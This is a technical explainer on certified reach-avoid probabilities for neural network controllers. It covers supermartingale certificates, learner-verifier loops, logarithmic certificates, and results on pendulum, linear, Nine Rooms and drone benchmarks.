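# Certified reach-avoid probabilities and horizons on neural control benchmarks

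## What a certified reach-avoid probability says

A neural network controller takes in the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and outputs a control action, such as a motor torque. Engineers usually train these networks by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network to earn more reward over many simulated trials. This improves average performance but gives no guarantee about how often the trained controller will fail. Nobody can work out the failure rate by reading the network either, since it may have tens of thousands of weights.

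A reach-avoid certificate provides that assurance for a common kind of task, in which the machine must reach a desired set of states without first entering a forbidden one. The certificate is a mathematical function of the state. If a computer can check that the function has certain properties across the whole state space, a theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of success. A typical result is "at least 92.1%" for a pendulum. How useful the bound is depends on what counts as success, what period it covers, and which equations describe the system.

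### The closed loop

The plant is the physical system under control, and the plant model is the set of equations, including random disturbances, that describe it. In discrete time the model and the controller fit together as

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, \omega_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ the control action, $\pi$ the controller (also called the policy) and $\omega_t$ a random disturbance with a known distribution. The loop is closed because each action depends on the current state and helps to produce the next one.

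The standard small example is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must balance upright. Two numbers describe it at any instant, the angle from upright $\theta$ (in radians) and the angular velocity $v$, so its state dimension is two. With the constants filled in, the version that Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, used is

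$$v_{t+1} = 0.9\,v_t + 0.75\sin\theta_t + 8\,u_t + 0.02\,\omega_{2,t}$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.05\,v_{t+1} + 0.01\,\omega_{1,t}$$

with a cap of 5 on the speed in either direction. The factor 0.9 is friction. The sine term is gravity, which pulls the rod further over once it leans. The action $u_t$ lies between −1 and 1. Each $\omega$ follows a triangular distribution, most likely near zero and impossible beyond −1 or 1, so no single disturbance ever changes the velocity by more than 0.02. Gaussian noise has no such limit.

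Three sets of states define the pendulum's reach-avoid task. The initial set contains the permitted starting states, which are all combinations of angle and velocity between −0.3 and 0.3. The target set is the smaller square where both are between −0.2 and 0.2. The unsafe set consists of two patches in which the rod leans by 0.6 to 0.7 radians (34 to 40 degrees) and is not moving back towards upright. The target set lies inside the initial set, so a pendulum that starts in the target set succeeds at step zero.

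### The event and the horizon

Success means that the state enters the target at some step and has not entered the unsafe set up to then. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, put the finite and the infinite case into one definition. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$P_H = \inf_{x_0 \in X_0} \Pr\nolimits_{x_0}\big[\,\exists\, t \le H:\ x_t \in X_T \ \text{ and }\ x_{t'} \notin X_U \text{ for all } t' \le t\,\big],$$

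where $X_0$, $X_T$ and $X_U$ are the initial, target and unsafe sets. The infimum picks out the worst starting state. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps allowed, and $H = \infty$ removes the deadline.

For reach-avoid tasks, guaranteeing a given probability over an infinite horizon is weaker than guaranteeing the same probability over a finite one. A run that succeeds within 30 steps also succeeds with no deadline, so any lower bound proved for 30 steps also holds for the infinite horizon, but the reverse is not true. Mazouz and colleagues tested a linearised aircraft model with three state variables and a linear controller, not a neural one. Using certificates of the same polynomial degree, they proved lower bounds of 0.55 for reaching the target safely within 10 steps, 0.82 within 20 and 0.99 within 30.

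For pure safety, where there is no target and the system only has to stay out of the unsafe set, the order is reversed, because staying safe forever is harder than staying safe for 30 steps. A reader comparing two horizons therefore has to know whether each result is for reach-avoid or pure safety.

### Where the guarantee stops

A reach-avoid guarantee ends when the state first enters the target. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) prove the guarantee by tracking the certificate's value along a run and setting it to zero from the first visit to the target onward, whatever the system does next.

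For "reached" to imply "stays", the target would also have to be a set that the system never leaves after entering, which *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) calls an absorbing set. The pendulum's target is not absorbing under any controller. Suppose the rod arrives at an angle of exactly 0.2. A disturbance close to the maximum adds almost 0.01 to the angle, and only a velocity of about −0.2 or lower cancels that. But the target contains no velocity below −0.2, and the noise prevents the controller from hitting −0.2 exactly, so the rod always has some chance of leaving the target at the next step. If it lands back in the initial set, the guarantee applies again with a new allowance for failure, and these allowances add up over many such excursions. If it lands elsewhere, the stated bound no longer applies. Control theorists treat the stronger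 requirement, "reach-avoid-stay", as a separate specification, and *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) cites separate work on it.

The theorem also applies only to the modelled plant, a pendulum with exactly these constants and this noise. If the rod is heavier, a bearing is worn or a gust of wind is stronger than modelled, even a very high certified probability no longer applies. Badings and colleagues leave robustness to perturbed dynamics for future work.

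### Three kinds of number

Papers on learned control report percentages backed by different kinds of evidence side by side. A certified probability is a proved lower bound on the true probability, which may be much higher. The bound holds for every starting state in the initial set and has no sampling error, because the verifier checks the whole state space rather than a sample of runs.

A statistical guarantee is based on samples, so it carries two probabilities. Žikelić and colleagues describe earlier methods that, with probability $1-\delta$, find an action that is safe in the current state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Here $\delta$ accounts for the risk that the samples were misleading. They object that the error accumulates at every state the system visits. If each step is safe with probability 0.999, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only about 37%, even before accounting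 for $\delta$. Some statistical guarantees don't work step by step, but they also hold only with a stated confidence.

A Monte Carlo estimate is the fraction of simulated runs that succeed. It estimates the true probability rather than a bound, so it can be too high or too low. It usually averages over starting states, whereas a certified probability covers the worst one. Simulated runs also have to stop at some point, even when the horizon is infinite, so the experimenter has to decide how to count runs that have reached neither the target set nor the unsafe set by then.

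### The highest threshold tried

A certified value is often the highest threshold that succeeded among those tried, so it may not be the highest the method could prove. Žikelić and colleagues ran their algorithm with several probability thresholds and reported the highest one for which it found a valid certificate within three hours, which was 92.1% for the pendulum. In *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which deals with continuous-time systems, the threshold is also an input, and a successful certificate proves that the reach-avoid probability is at least that value.

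Badings and colleagues tried seven thresholds on the same pendulum task, from 80% to 99.9999%, and verified the highest in all ten repetitions. They tried nothing higher, so the result gives no reason to think that 99.99999% would have failed. The rise from 92.1% also doesn't mean that the older controller failed in 7.9% of runs. The two groups used different proof techniques, and both methods adjust the controller during the search, so the two numbers also describe different controllers.

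Some methods maximise the bound directly. Mazouz and colleagues use an optimiser to search for the largest provable bound among polynomial certificates of a given degree. A richer family of functions may still give a much higher bound.

### How little simulation can confirm

Simulation looks like the obvious check on a certified value, and for modest probabilities it works well. For high ones it becomes expensive quickly. Suppose the true failure rate is $q$ and $n$ independent runs produce no failure. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $q$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

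$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand runs without a failure thus support, at most, the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. One failure among them raises that limit to about $4.7/n$, or 0.47%.

| Success probability to support | Failure-free runs needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
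| 99.99% | 29,956 |
| 99.9999% | about 3 million |

A computer can easily simulate three million runs of a two-dimensional pendulum. That many runs may be impractical with a detailed vehicle simulator, and they are close to impossible on hardware, since a physical pendulum at ten seconds per run would need almost a year of uninterrupted trials. The runs would also support the figure only for the mix of starting states that the experimenter sampled. These limits are the main reason to want a proof at high probabilities. They are also why outsiders can rarely tell from published simulations how conservative such a proof is. Badings and colleagues, for instance, report verification times but no simulated success rates to compare with their 99.9999%.

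### The looseness ratio

Where both numbers exist, the natural comparison is to subtract one from the other, and this can mislead. Take a controller with a certified probability of 90% and a simulated success rate of 99.9%. The gap is 9.9 percentage points, which sounds tolerable. In terms of failures, the certificate allows up to 1,000 in 10,000 runs and the simulation shows 10. The looseness ratio captures this by dividing the certified failure bound (one minus the certified probability) by the simulated failure rate:

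$$\frac{1 - 0.90}{1 - 0.999} = \frac{0.1}{0.001} = 100.$$

A system with 50% certified and 59.9% simulated has the same gap of 9.9 points, but its ratio is only about 1.25.

The aircraft model shows how much the ratio can change with the proof when the aircraft and its controller stay the same. Mazouz and colleagues found a success rate of 0.99 in simulation. With one fixed polynomial for all time steps and no deadline, they certified 0.00 at degrees 10 and 20 and 0.90 at degree 24, which gives ratios of 100 and 10. With a certificate that changes over time, they certified 0.98, a ratio of 2. A certified value of zero means only that this search produced no useful bound, so it is no evidence that the system fails.

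The ratio is uncertain because the simulated success rate is an estimate. For a two-dimensional linear system, Mazouz and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with a success rate of 0.96, and their best certificate proved 0.95. The ratio is 0.05/0.04, or 1.25, but the 95% confidence interval for the simulated rate runs from roughly 0.948 to 0.972. That interval includes 0.95, so the proof may not be loose at all. When a simulation produces no failures, the ratio has no finite value, but the 3/n rule gives a lower bound. For example, a certified probability of 90% and 1,000 runs without failure imply a ratio of at least about 33, at 95% confidence. A ratio clearly below one would suggest that the proof or the code contains a mistake, or that the simulation did not match the verified model.

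Averaging over starting states may account for part of the ratio. If an experimenter draws the pendulum's starting states uniformly from the initial set, 44% of them already lie in the target and succeed at once. The average failure rate is then at most 56% of the rate from the worst starting state, so the ratio is 1.8 or more even if the certified bound is exact.

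## The first certificates for pendulum, linear and obstacle-avoidance tasks

The 92.1% for the pendulum comes from the method that started this line of results. Žikelić and colleagues presented it at AAAI 2023 as the first to give reach-avoid guarantees with no time limit for general nonlinear systems with random disturbances. Most earlier methods divided the continuous state space into finitely many cells and computed probabilities for those. Their approximation error grows with every time step, so they suit only short, fixed horizons. Other methods searched for polynomial certificates and needed a polynomial model of the system.

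Žikelić and colleagues used neural networks for both the controller and the certificate. They assumed little about the plant model beyond a bounded state space and a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change with its input.

### Four conditions and the bound they imply

The certificate is a reach-avoid supermartingale, or RASM. It is a continuous function $V$ that gives every state a number, roughly a measure of how close the state is to trouble. For a desired probability $p$, let $\lambda = 1/(1-p)$. The function has to meet four conditions:

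1. $V(x) \ge 0$ in every state.
2. $V(x) \le 1$ in every initial state.
3. $V(x) \ge \lambda$ in every unsafe state.
4. There is a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, in every state outside the target where $V(x) \le \lambda$, the expected value of $V$ after one step is at most $V(x) - \varepsilon$.

Control theorists have long used a similar tool, the Lyapunov function, for systems without noise. Its value falls at every step, so it never rises above its starting level. Noise makes some rises unavoidable, so a RASM only has to fall on average. The gap between the starting level and the unsafe level then limits the probability that its value ever rises to the unsafe level.

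The proof follows $V$ along a single run, using a sequence $Z_t$ that equals $V(x_t)$ until the state enters the target or $V$ reaches $\lambda$. From that step on, $Z_t$ stays at 0 if the state entered the target first, or at $\lambda$ if $V$ reached $\lambda$ first.

Before either event, condition 4 makes the expected next value of $V$ at least $\varepsilon$ lower than the current one. Replacing $V$ by 0 or by $\lambda$ when the run stops can only lower this expected value further. So the expected next value of $Z_t$ never exceeds its current value, which makes $Z_t$ a supermartingale.

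The run must also stop, because $Z_t$ starts at 1 or below, can't become negative, and decreases by at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average. The expected number of steps is at most $1/\varepsilon$, so the sequence ends at either 0 or $\lambda$ with probability 1.

The last step uses a classical result, the maximal inequality for nonnegative supermartingales:

$$\Pr\Big[\sup_{t \ge 0} Z_t \ge \lambda\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z_0]}{\lambda} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda} \;=\; 1-p.$$

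A gambling example shows why it holds. If no game favours the player, a gambler who starts with one coin and can't borrow has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding ten coins, because a higher chance would make the expected holdings exceed the starting coin. In the same way, if $Z_t$ ends at $\lambda$ with probability $q$, its expected final value is at least $q\lambda$. This can't exceed the starting value, which is at most 1, so $q$ is at most $1/\lambda$.

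Condition 3 ensures that $V$ reaches $\lambda$ in every run that enters the unsafe set before reaching the target. Runs in which $V$ reaches $\lambda$ have a total probability of at most $1-p$, and the others reach the target safely. The proof counts all runs in which $V$ reaches $\lambda$ as failures, even if the state never becomes unsafe, so the true success rate may be higher than $p$.

The required level rises steeply with the probability. It is 10 for $p = 0.9$, 100 for $p = 0.99$, and one million for $p = 0.999999$. It would be infinite for $p = 1$, so the method can't certify that probability unless the unsafe set is empty.

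### The learner and the verifier

The theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a function, so Žikelić and colleagues search for one with two programs that run in a loop. A learner proposes a controller and a candidate certificate, each a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units. A verifier tries to prove that the candidate meets the four conditions. If it fails, it returns the states where it found violations, the learner trains on them, and the loop repeats.

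Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, first trains the controller with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. The learner then adjusts the controller and certificate networks to reduce a penalty for violating conditions 2 to 4 at sample states. A further penalty discourages large Lipschitz constants. Condition 1 needs no check because the certificate's output layer can't produce negative numbers.

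To check conditions 2 and 3, the verifier divides the state space into a grid and bounds $V$ on each cell with interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and yields a range guaranteed to contain every output.

Condition 4 is harder, since it involves an average over random disturbances. The verifier divides the possible disturbances into small cells, takes an upper bound on $V$ in each, and weights the bounds by probability. It does this only at the grid points, of which there are finitely many, so it needs a safety margin to cover the states in between. If every state lies within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point $\tilde{x}$, the check is

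$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(f(\tilde{x}, \pi(\tilde{x}), \omega))\big] \;<\; V(\tilde{x}) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\big),$$

where $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the plant model and the controller. Each part of $K$ covers one thing that can change between the grid point and a nearby state. The current value of $V$ can differ by $\tau L_V$. The action can differ by $\tau L_\pi$, so the plant model's input can differ by $\tau(L_\pi + 1)$, the next state by $L_f$ times that, and the next value of $V$ by $L_V$ times that again.

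The pendulum's unsafe set lies 0.3 away from its initial set, and $V$ has to rise from at most 1 to at least $\lambda$ over that distance. Badings and colleagues point out that $L_V$ must therefore be at least $(\lambda - 1)/0.3$, which is 30 for $p = 0.9$. The pendulum's equations give $L_f = 8.4$, because the motor has a strong effect on the velocity. With a gentle controller with $L_\pi = 1$, $K$ is at least $30 \times (8.4 \times 2 + 1) = 534$.

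In the initial states outside the target, $V$ is at most 1 and its expected next value can't be negative. The margin $\tau K$ therefore has to be below 1, which requires $\tau$ below 0.0019. A uniform grid that fine has about 560,000 points, which a computer can check easily. The same calculation for $p = 0.999999$ gives about $7 \times 10^{15}$ points. Badings and colleagues later avoided most of this growth by training the logarithm of the certificate (a logRASM) instead.

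The loop ends when the verifier accepts a candidate or the time runs out. If the time runs out, the result is "unknown", which is not evidence that the controller is unsafe.

After a success, rescaling $V$ can slightly raise the certified probability. Suppose $V$ is at most 1 on the initial set, at least 10 on the unsafe set, and at least 0.2 everywhere. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.8 keeps the initial bound at 1 but raises the unsafe bound to 12.25. The certified probability then rises from 90% to 91.8% without new training.

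### The highest verified values

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. Each has two state variables, bounded triangular noise and no time limit.

The pendulum task is the one described earlier. The 2D linear system has a cap on the control action but is otherwise linear. Its initial set consists of two thin strips right next to the target, and the nearest unsafe state is more than 1 unit away.

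In the obstacle-avoidance task, an agent starts near the left or right edge of a square and has to reach the centre. There is one obstacle at the middle of the top edge and another at the middle of the bottom edge. As the agent gets closer to an obstacle, its actions have less effect and the dynamics pull it in more strongly.

The comparison method starts from an older certificate, the ranking supermartingale (RSM), which proves that a system reaches its target with probability 1 but doesn't account for the unsafe set. Žikelić and colleagues trained an RSM, rescaled it to meet conditions 1 and 2, and found its lowest value in the unsafe set. They allowed three hours for each run.

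| Task | Largest disturbance per step | RSM baseline | RASM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D linear system | 0.01 | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.02 | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Obstacle avoidance | 0.05 | Failed | 90.4% |

On the pendulum, the certified failure bound fell from 52.1% to 7.9% as the certificate's lowest level in the unsafe set rose from about 1.9 to about 12.7. RSM training doesn't refer to the unsafe set, so it does nothing to make the RSM high there. The comparison therefore supports training for reaching and avoiding at once, but the RSM is a weak baseline. No other method at the time covered the same problem.

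None of these values is close to what the tasks allow. In the linear system, an action of 0.15 towards the centre takes every initial state into the target in one step, whatever the disturbance. The pendulum's motor can bring the next velocity to within 0.02 of any value in the modelled range. A simple rule that swings the rod back at a speed of 0.5 until the angle is below 0.15, then stops it, therefore succeeds under any sequence of disturbances.

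So a perfect controller exists for each task. The shortfalls of 6.7% and 7.9% must come from the learned controllers, the proofs, or both. Simulated success rates would help separate the two, but Žikelić and colleagues report none.

### Repairing a briefly trained controller

For the results above, PPO trained the controllers for 100 iterations before the search began. A second experiment used only 20 iterations, to produce controllers that were likely to be unsafe.

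Žikelić and colleagues first kept these controllers fixed and trained only a certificate, which failed on all three tasks after 7 to 10 rounds of the loop. They then trained the controller as well. This certified a reach-avoid probability of 96.7% on the linear system after four rounds and 80.9% on obstacle avoidance after three. It failed again on the pendulum, which they take as a sign that the method needs a decent controller to start from.

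The failures with fixed controllers show that the verifier may be unable to certify an existing network, even one trained on a sensible reward. The certified controller is also a different network from the one that reinforcement learning produced. The same difficulty persists in 2026. *Training with Hard Constraints* describes engineers repeatedly retraining deep controllers and trying to certify them, with little guidance on what to change.

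For the linear system, the certified probability was higher after 20 iterations of pre-training (96.7%) than after 100 (93.3%), although the task was the same. Differences of a few percentage points may therefore reflect how a particular search went.

### Chaining certificates in Nine Rooms

Longer tasks make the search harder, so Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) split a long task into short ones, certified each separately, and joined the results. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* describes their method, CLAPS.

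Their benchmark, Stochastic Nine Rooms, is a square floor divided into a three-by-three grid of rooms. The state is the agent's position, so it is again two-dimensional. At each step the agent can move by up to 0.1 in each direction, and bounded triangular noise disturbs the move. The agent starts near the centre of one corner room and has to reach the centre of the opposite corner room without touching a wall.

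The original method couldn't certify this task directly. The controller that PPO trained for the whole route sometimes hit a wall, and the search ended without any guarantee.

CLAPS represents the task as a graph. Each node is a small square at the centre of a room, and each edge is a reach-avoid task from one square to another, with its own controller and RASM. The target set of one edge is the initial set of the next.

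The guarantees can be multiplied because a RASM's bound holds for every state in its initial set, so it doesn't matter where in the square the previous controller leaves the agent. If the agent reaches the first square safely with probability at least $p_1$, and from anywhere in that square safely reaches the second with probability at least $p_2$, it completes both parts with probability at least $p_1 p_2$. The algorithm processes the rooms in order, searches for the highest certifiable probability on each edge, and keeps the best product found for each room. Each edge had a time limit of four hours.

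The table lists the edges that Žikelić and colleagues certified with CLAPS, from strongest guarantee to weakest. The coordinates give a room's column and row, starting from (0,0) in the corner where the agent begins.

| Edge | Certified probability |
|---|---|
| (0,0) to (1,0) | 75.1% |
| (2,1) to (2,2) | 74.5% |
| (1,1) to (1,2) | 73.3% |
| (0,0) to (0,1) | 72.3% |
| (0,1) to (1,1) | 72.2% |
| (1,0) to (2,0) | 71.4% |
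| (1,2) to (2,1) | 68.5% |
| (0,1) to (2,1) | 61.5% |
| (0,0) to (2,0) | 57.7% |

The best route to the goal goes through (0,1) and (2,1), and its guarantee is

$$0.723 \times 0.615 \times 0.745 \approx 0.33.$$

The simplest route, through the corner room (2,0), is missing because the search found no certificate for leaving that room towards the goal. An engineer who had picked that route by hand would have had no certificate for it.

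A guaranteed success rate of 33% is far too low to be useful for a machine that can hit walls. In the runs that Žikelić and colleagues plotted, the three chained controllers never touched a wall. This suggests that the true success rate is well above 33%, though the plots don't provide an estimate of it.

Because the edge probabilities multiply, guaranteeing 90% over three edges would require about 96.5% on each. Splitting a route into more edges doesn't necessarily help. The certified probability of going from (0,0) to (2,0) is 57.7% as a single edge, but $0.751 \times 0.714$, or 53.6%, with a stop at (1,0).

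### A tighter bound from the same certificate

Since every percentage point counts in a product, the CLAPS paper also proves that a RASM implies more than the original theorem extracted from it. The new bound is

$$\Pr[\text{reach-avoid}] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\gamma^N}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\gamma < 1$ is a factor by which $V$ shrinks on average at each step, and every RASM has one. $N$ is the smallest number of steps in which $V$ could climb from 1 to $\lambda$. If no step moves the state by more than $\Delta$, $V$ changes by at most $L_V\Delta$ per step, and $N$ is $(\lambda - 1)/(L_V\Delta)$ rounded down.

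The proof rescales the earlier sequence by dividing $V$ by $\gamma^t$. The result is still a supermartingale because $V$ shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ on average. A run that reaches $\lambda$ does so at step $N$ or later, when the rescaled value is at least $\lambda/\gamma^N$. Applying the maximal inequality at this higher level gives the new bound.

Žikelić and colleagues illustrate the gain with $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_V = 5$ and $\Delta = 0.1$. The bound rises from 90% to 91.8% at $\lambda = 10$, and from 99% to 99.87% at $\lambda = 100$. They describe the improvement as exponential in $\lambda$.

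The second example is not valid, however. The shrinking condition has to apply at all levels up to $\lambda$, and at $V = 100$ a factor of 0.99 requires an expected drop of 1 in a single step. With these constants, $V$ can't change by more than 0.5 per step, so the smallest possible factor is 0.995, which gives a bound of 99.63%.

In general, when $\lambda$ is large compared with the biggest one-step change in $V$, $\gamma^N$ can't fall much below $1/e$, or 0.37, so the new theorem can cut the certified failure bound by a factor of up to about 2.7. This gain matters for a chain of edges, but very high probabilities still require very high certificate values.

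### When part of the floor changes

All of these guarantees assume that the plant model is correct. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) examines how much of a certificate still holds when the dynamics change in an unknown way within one known part of the state space. Its example is a warehouse robot in a Nine Rooms layout, where spilled water or an unknown obstacle in one room makes the old model wrong there.

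Their answer needs only the lowest value $c$ that the old certificate takes in the affected region. If the certified probability was $\rho$, the probability that still holds is

$$\min\left(\rho,\; 1 - \frac{1}{c}\right).$$

The reasoning is the same as in the original proof. We treat the whole affected region as unsafe. Outside it, the dynamics are unchanged, so the certificate still falls on average. A run must reach level $c$ to enter the region, and by the maximal inequality, the probability of reaching that level is at most $1/c$.

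Lutz and colleagues also prove that no higher value is possible for this certificate without further assumptions, because the change might trap the robot in the region permanently. If $c$ is below 1, the certificate gives no guarantee.

In one room-to-room task, the original certificate guaranteed a reach-avoid probability of 88%. An obstacle then appeared in a room the robot didn't need to visit. The certificate's values were lower there than in the walls, with a minimum of about 3.3, so the guarantee dropped to 70%. The controller and its usual path hadn't changed. The guarantee dropped because the certificate's values had not previously had to be high in that room.

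For a chain of controllers, the method updates the probability of every edge and then searches for the best remaining route. In the warehouse example, the guaranteed probability for the old route through the affected room fell to zero. A different route used four existing controllers with certified probabilities of 0.88, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.62, which together guarantee a probability of at least 33%.

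Lutz and colleagues tested this on seven changes, each affecting one room, and repeated each test with five random seeds. They compared it with full re-certification using Badings and colleagues' newer method, which treated the changed room as unsafe. The table gives the average guarantee for the whole route.

| Method | Changed room next to the goal | Other rooms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeRecycle | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
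| Re-certification starting from the old certificate | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Re-certification from scratch | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

VeRecycle needed about a thousandth of the computation of full re-certification, since it trains nothing and only bounds the old certificate over one region. For most rooms it did as well as the slower methods. It did worse when the change was next to the goal, because both edges into the goal room had certificates with needlessly low values near the change. Retraining can raise those values, which no alternative route could avoid.

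Re-certification from scratch did worst everywhere, even though it was free to find any certificate that the other two methods could have used.

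## Certificates up to 99.9999% in two to four dimensions

The re-certification runs in the Nine Rooms comparison used the method that Badings and colleagues presented at CAV 2025. This method keeps the reach-avoid supermartingale and the learner-verifier loop, but it certifies 99.9999% on the pendulum, where the original work certified 92.1%, which lowers the certified failure bound from 79,000 to 1 in a million runs.

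Most of this gain came from training the logarithm of a RASM instead of the RASM itself, and from giving the verifier a tighter estimate of how steep the neural networks are.

### Why a high probability needs a steep certificate

To certify a reach-avoid probability $p$, a RASM must increase from 1 on the initial set to $1/(1-p)$ on the unsafe set. These sets are 0.3 apart on the pendulum, so the RASM's Lipschitz constant must be at least 30 for a probability of 90% and about 3.3 million for 99.9999%.

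Because of this steepness, the verifier needs an extremely fine grid, and the learner has to train a network whose output goes from at most 1 to a million within a short distance.

A logarithmic RASM, or logRASM, is a function $V$ whose exponential is a RASM. It has to meet three conditions:

1. $V(x) \le 0$ in every initial state.
2. $V(x) \ge \log\frac{1}{1-p}$ in every unsafe state.
3. There is a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, in every state outside the target where $V$ is below that level, $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp V(x_{t+1})] \le V(x_t) - \varepsilon$.

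The certificate no longer needs a separate nonnegativity requirement, because an exponential is always positive. $V$ now has to rise by only the logarithm of the old height. For the pendulum, the minimum Lipschitz constants compare as follows.

| Certified probability | RASM level in unsafe states | Minimum $L_V$, RASM | logRASM level in unsafe states | Minimum $L_V$, logRASM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
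| 90% | 10 | 30 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| 99% | 100 | 330 | 4.6 | 15 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 33,330 | 9.2 | 31 |
| 99.9999% | 1,000,000 | 3.3 million | 13.8 | 46 |

Each further 1,000-fold reduction in the failure bound adds only 6.9 to the height. A certificate for 99.9999999% would need a Lipschitz constant of at least 69 on the pendulum, so steepness alone gives no reason to expect certification to fail just above the highest threshold Badings and colleagues tried.

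### How the logarithm loosens the check

Representing a function by its logarithm $V$ helps because of how the error between grid points enters the proof. The function is no flatter, since $\exp(V)$ still rises to a million.

Let $x$ be any state in the cell around a grid point $\tilde{x}$. For the same disturbance, the next values of $V$ from these two states differ by at most $\tau K$, where $\tau$ is the grid spacing and $K = L_V L_f (L_\pi + 1)$. Exponentiation turns this additive error into a factor $e^{\tau K}$. The factor is the same for every disturbance, so it can come out of the expectation:

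$$\mathbb{E}\big[\exp V(f(x,\pi(x),\omega))\big] \;\le\; e^{\tau K}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\exp V(f(\tilde{x},\pi(\tilde{x}),\omega))\big].$$

The verifier therefore only has to confirm at each grid point that

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp V(f(\tilde{x},\pi(\tilde{x}),\omega))\big] \;<\; V_{\mathrm{LB}}(\tilde{x}) - \tau K,$$

where $V_{\mathrm{LB}}$ is a lower bound on $V$ within the cell.

For the underlying RASM, this makes the margin a percentage of the local value. The original check subtracts the same amount everywhere, and that amount has to be large enough for the steepest part of the function, near the unsafe set. It is too large for states near the start, where the RASM is around 1.

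Badings and colleagues illustrate the difference for $p = 0.9999$ at a grid point where $V$ is 5 and $\exp(V)$ is 148.4. With $K = 20$ and $\tau = 0.001$, the logarithmic check lowers the limit on the expected next value to $\exp(4.98)$, or 145.5. A check on $\exp(V)$ with its global Lipschitz constant would subtract 200 and leave a limit of −51.6, which no positive function can meet. This second check would need a grid more than 60 times finer in each dimension to match the logarithmic one.

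For the same reason, the estimate of $7 \times 10^{15}$ grid points to certify 99.9999% on the pendulum shrinks to about 1.3 million with $L_V = 46$, the same gentle controller and a logRASM that falls by 1 per step.

The drawback of using the logarithm is that Condition 3 concerns the average of $\exp(V)$, which gives extra weight to disturbances that push $V$ up. When $V$ changes little per step, the left side of the condition is roughly the average next value of $V$ plus half its variance. $V$ must therefore fall on average by more than this variance term, which grows with the square of both the steepness of $V$ and the size of the noise.

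In a one-dimensional example, suppose $V$ rises by 46 per unit of distance and the disturbance is triangular with a maximum of 0.02 per step, like the one on the pendulum's velocity. The controller moves the state back by $d$ per step on average. Condition 3 then holds whenever $d$ is above about 0.0015, less than a tenth of the largest disturbance. If disturbances were ten times as large, $d$ would have to be above about 0.10, nearly 70 times as much. High certified values are therefore easy to obtain only when the noise is small compared with what the controller can do.

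### Measuring how steep a network is

The verifier needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each network, and computing the exact constant is intractable. Žikelić and colleagues obtained this bound by multiplying bounds for the individual layers. The product reflects the worst case in every layer at once, even when no input produces it.

Badings and colleagues use the fact that some neurons affect the output more than others. Their example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, with the weights

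$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The usual bound multiplies the largest column sums of absolute values in the two matrices, 5 and 2, to get 10. But the first hidden neuron has half as much weight in the output as the second. Counting its changes at half value lowers the first column's sum from $4 + 1$ to $2 + 1$, and the bound drops to $3 \times 2 = 6$. For larger networks, an algorithm works backwards from the output layer to find the best factor for each neuron's changes.

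The activation function allows a further reduction. ReLU, a common choice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so it equals half the identity plus half the absolute value. For the identity half, the two matrices can be multiplied before taking the norm, which lets opposite signs cancel and lowers the value from 6 to 2. The absolute-value half stays at 6, so the average is 4. This is exact for this small network, because the output changes at a rate of 4 with the first input whenever only the first hidden neuron is active.

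The bounds on the trained networks are looser. For the pendulum certificates at 99.9999%, the average bound was 120. LipBaB, a slower algorithm that refines its answer over time, placed the average Lipschitz constant between 67 and 81 with a limit of ten minutes per network. A tighter bound would allow a coarser grid, but LipBaB usually needed more than 100 seconds to improve on a value that the new method computes in 0.2 milliseconds. A typical search involves 3 to 10 rounds of verification at about 20 seconds each, so computing the tighter bound may take more time than it saves.

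### The certified values

Badings and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, all with no time limit on reaching the target. Three are the pendulum, linear system and obstacle-avoidance tasks from the original work. A fourth keeps the linear system's equations but places the unsafe set between the start and the target. The triple integrator extends the linear system to three state variables. The planar robot also has three state variables, two for position and one for speed, and must steer around an obstacle. The last task uses a drone model with four state variables.

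Before each search, the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO trained a controller for 100,000 steps, which took less than 30 seconds. The controller and certificate networks had three hidden layers of 128 neurons, except for the drone's, which had two. The verifier started with a coarse grid and refined it only where a finer grid could turn a failed check into a pass. If a grid point itself broke a condition, refinement could not help, so the verifier returned the point to the learner.

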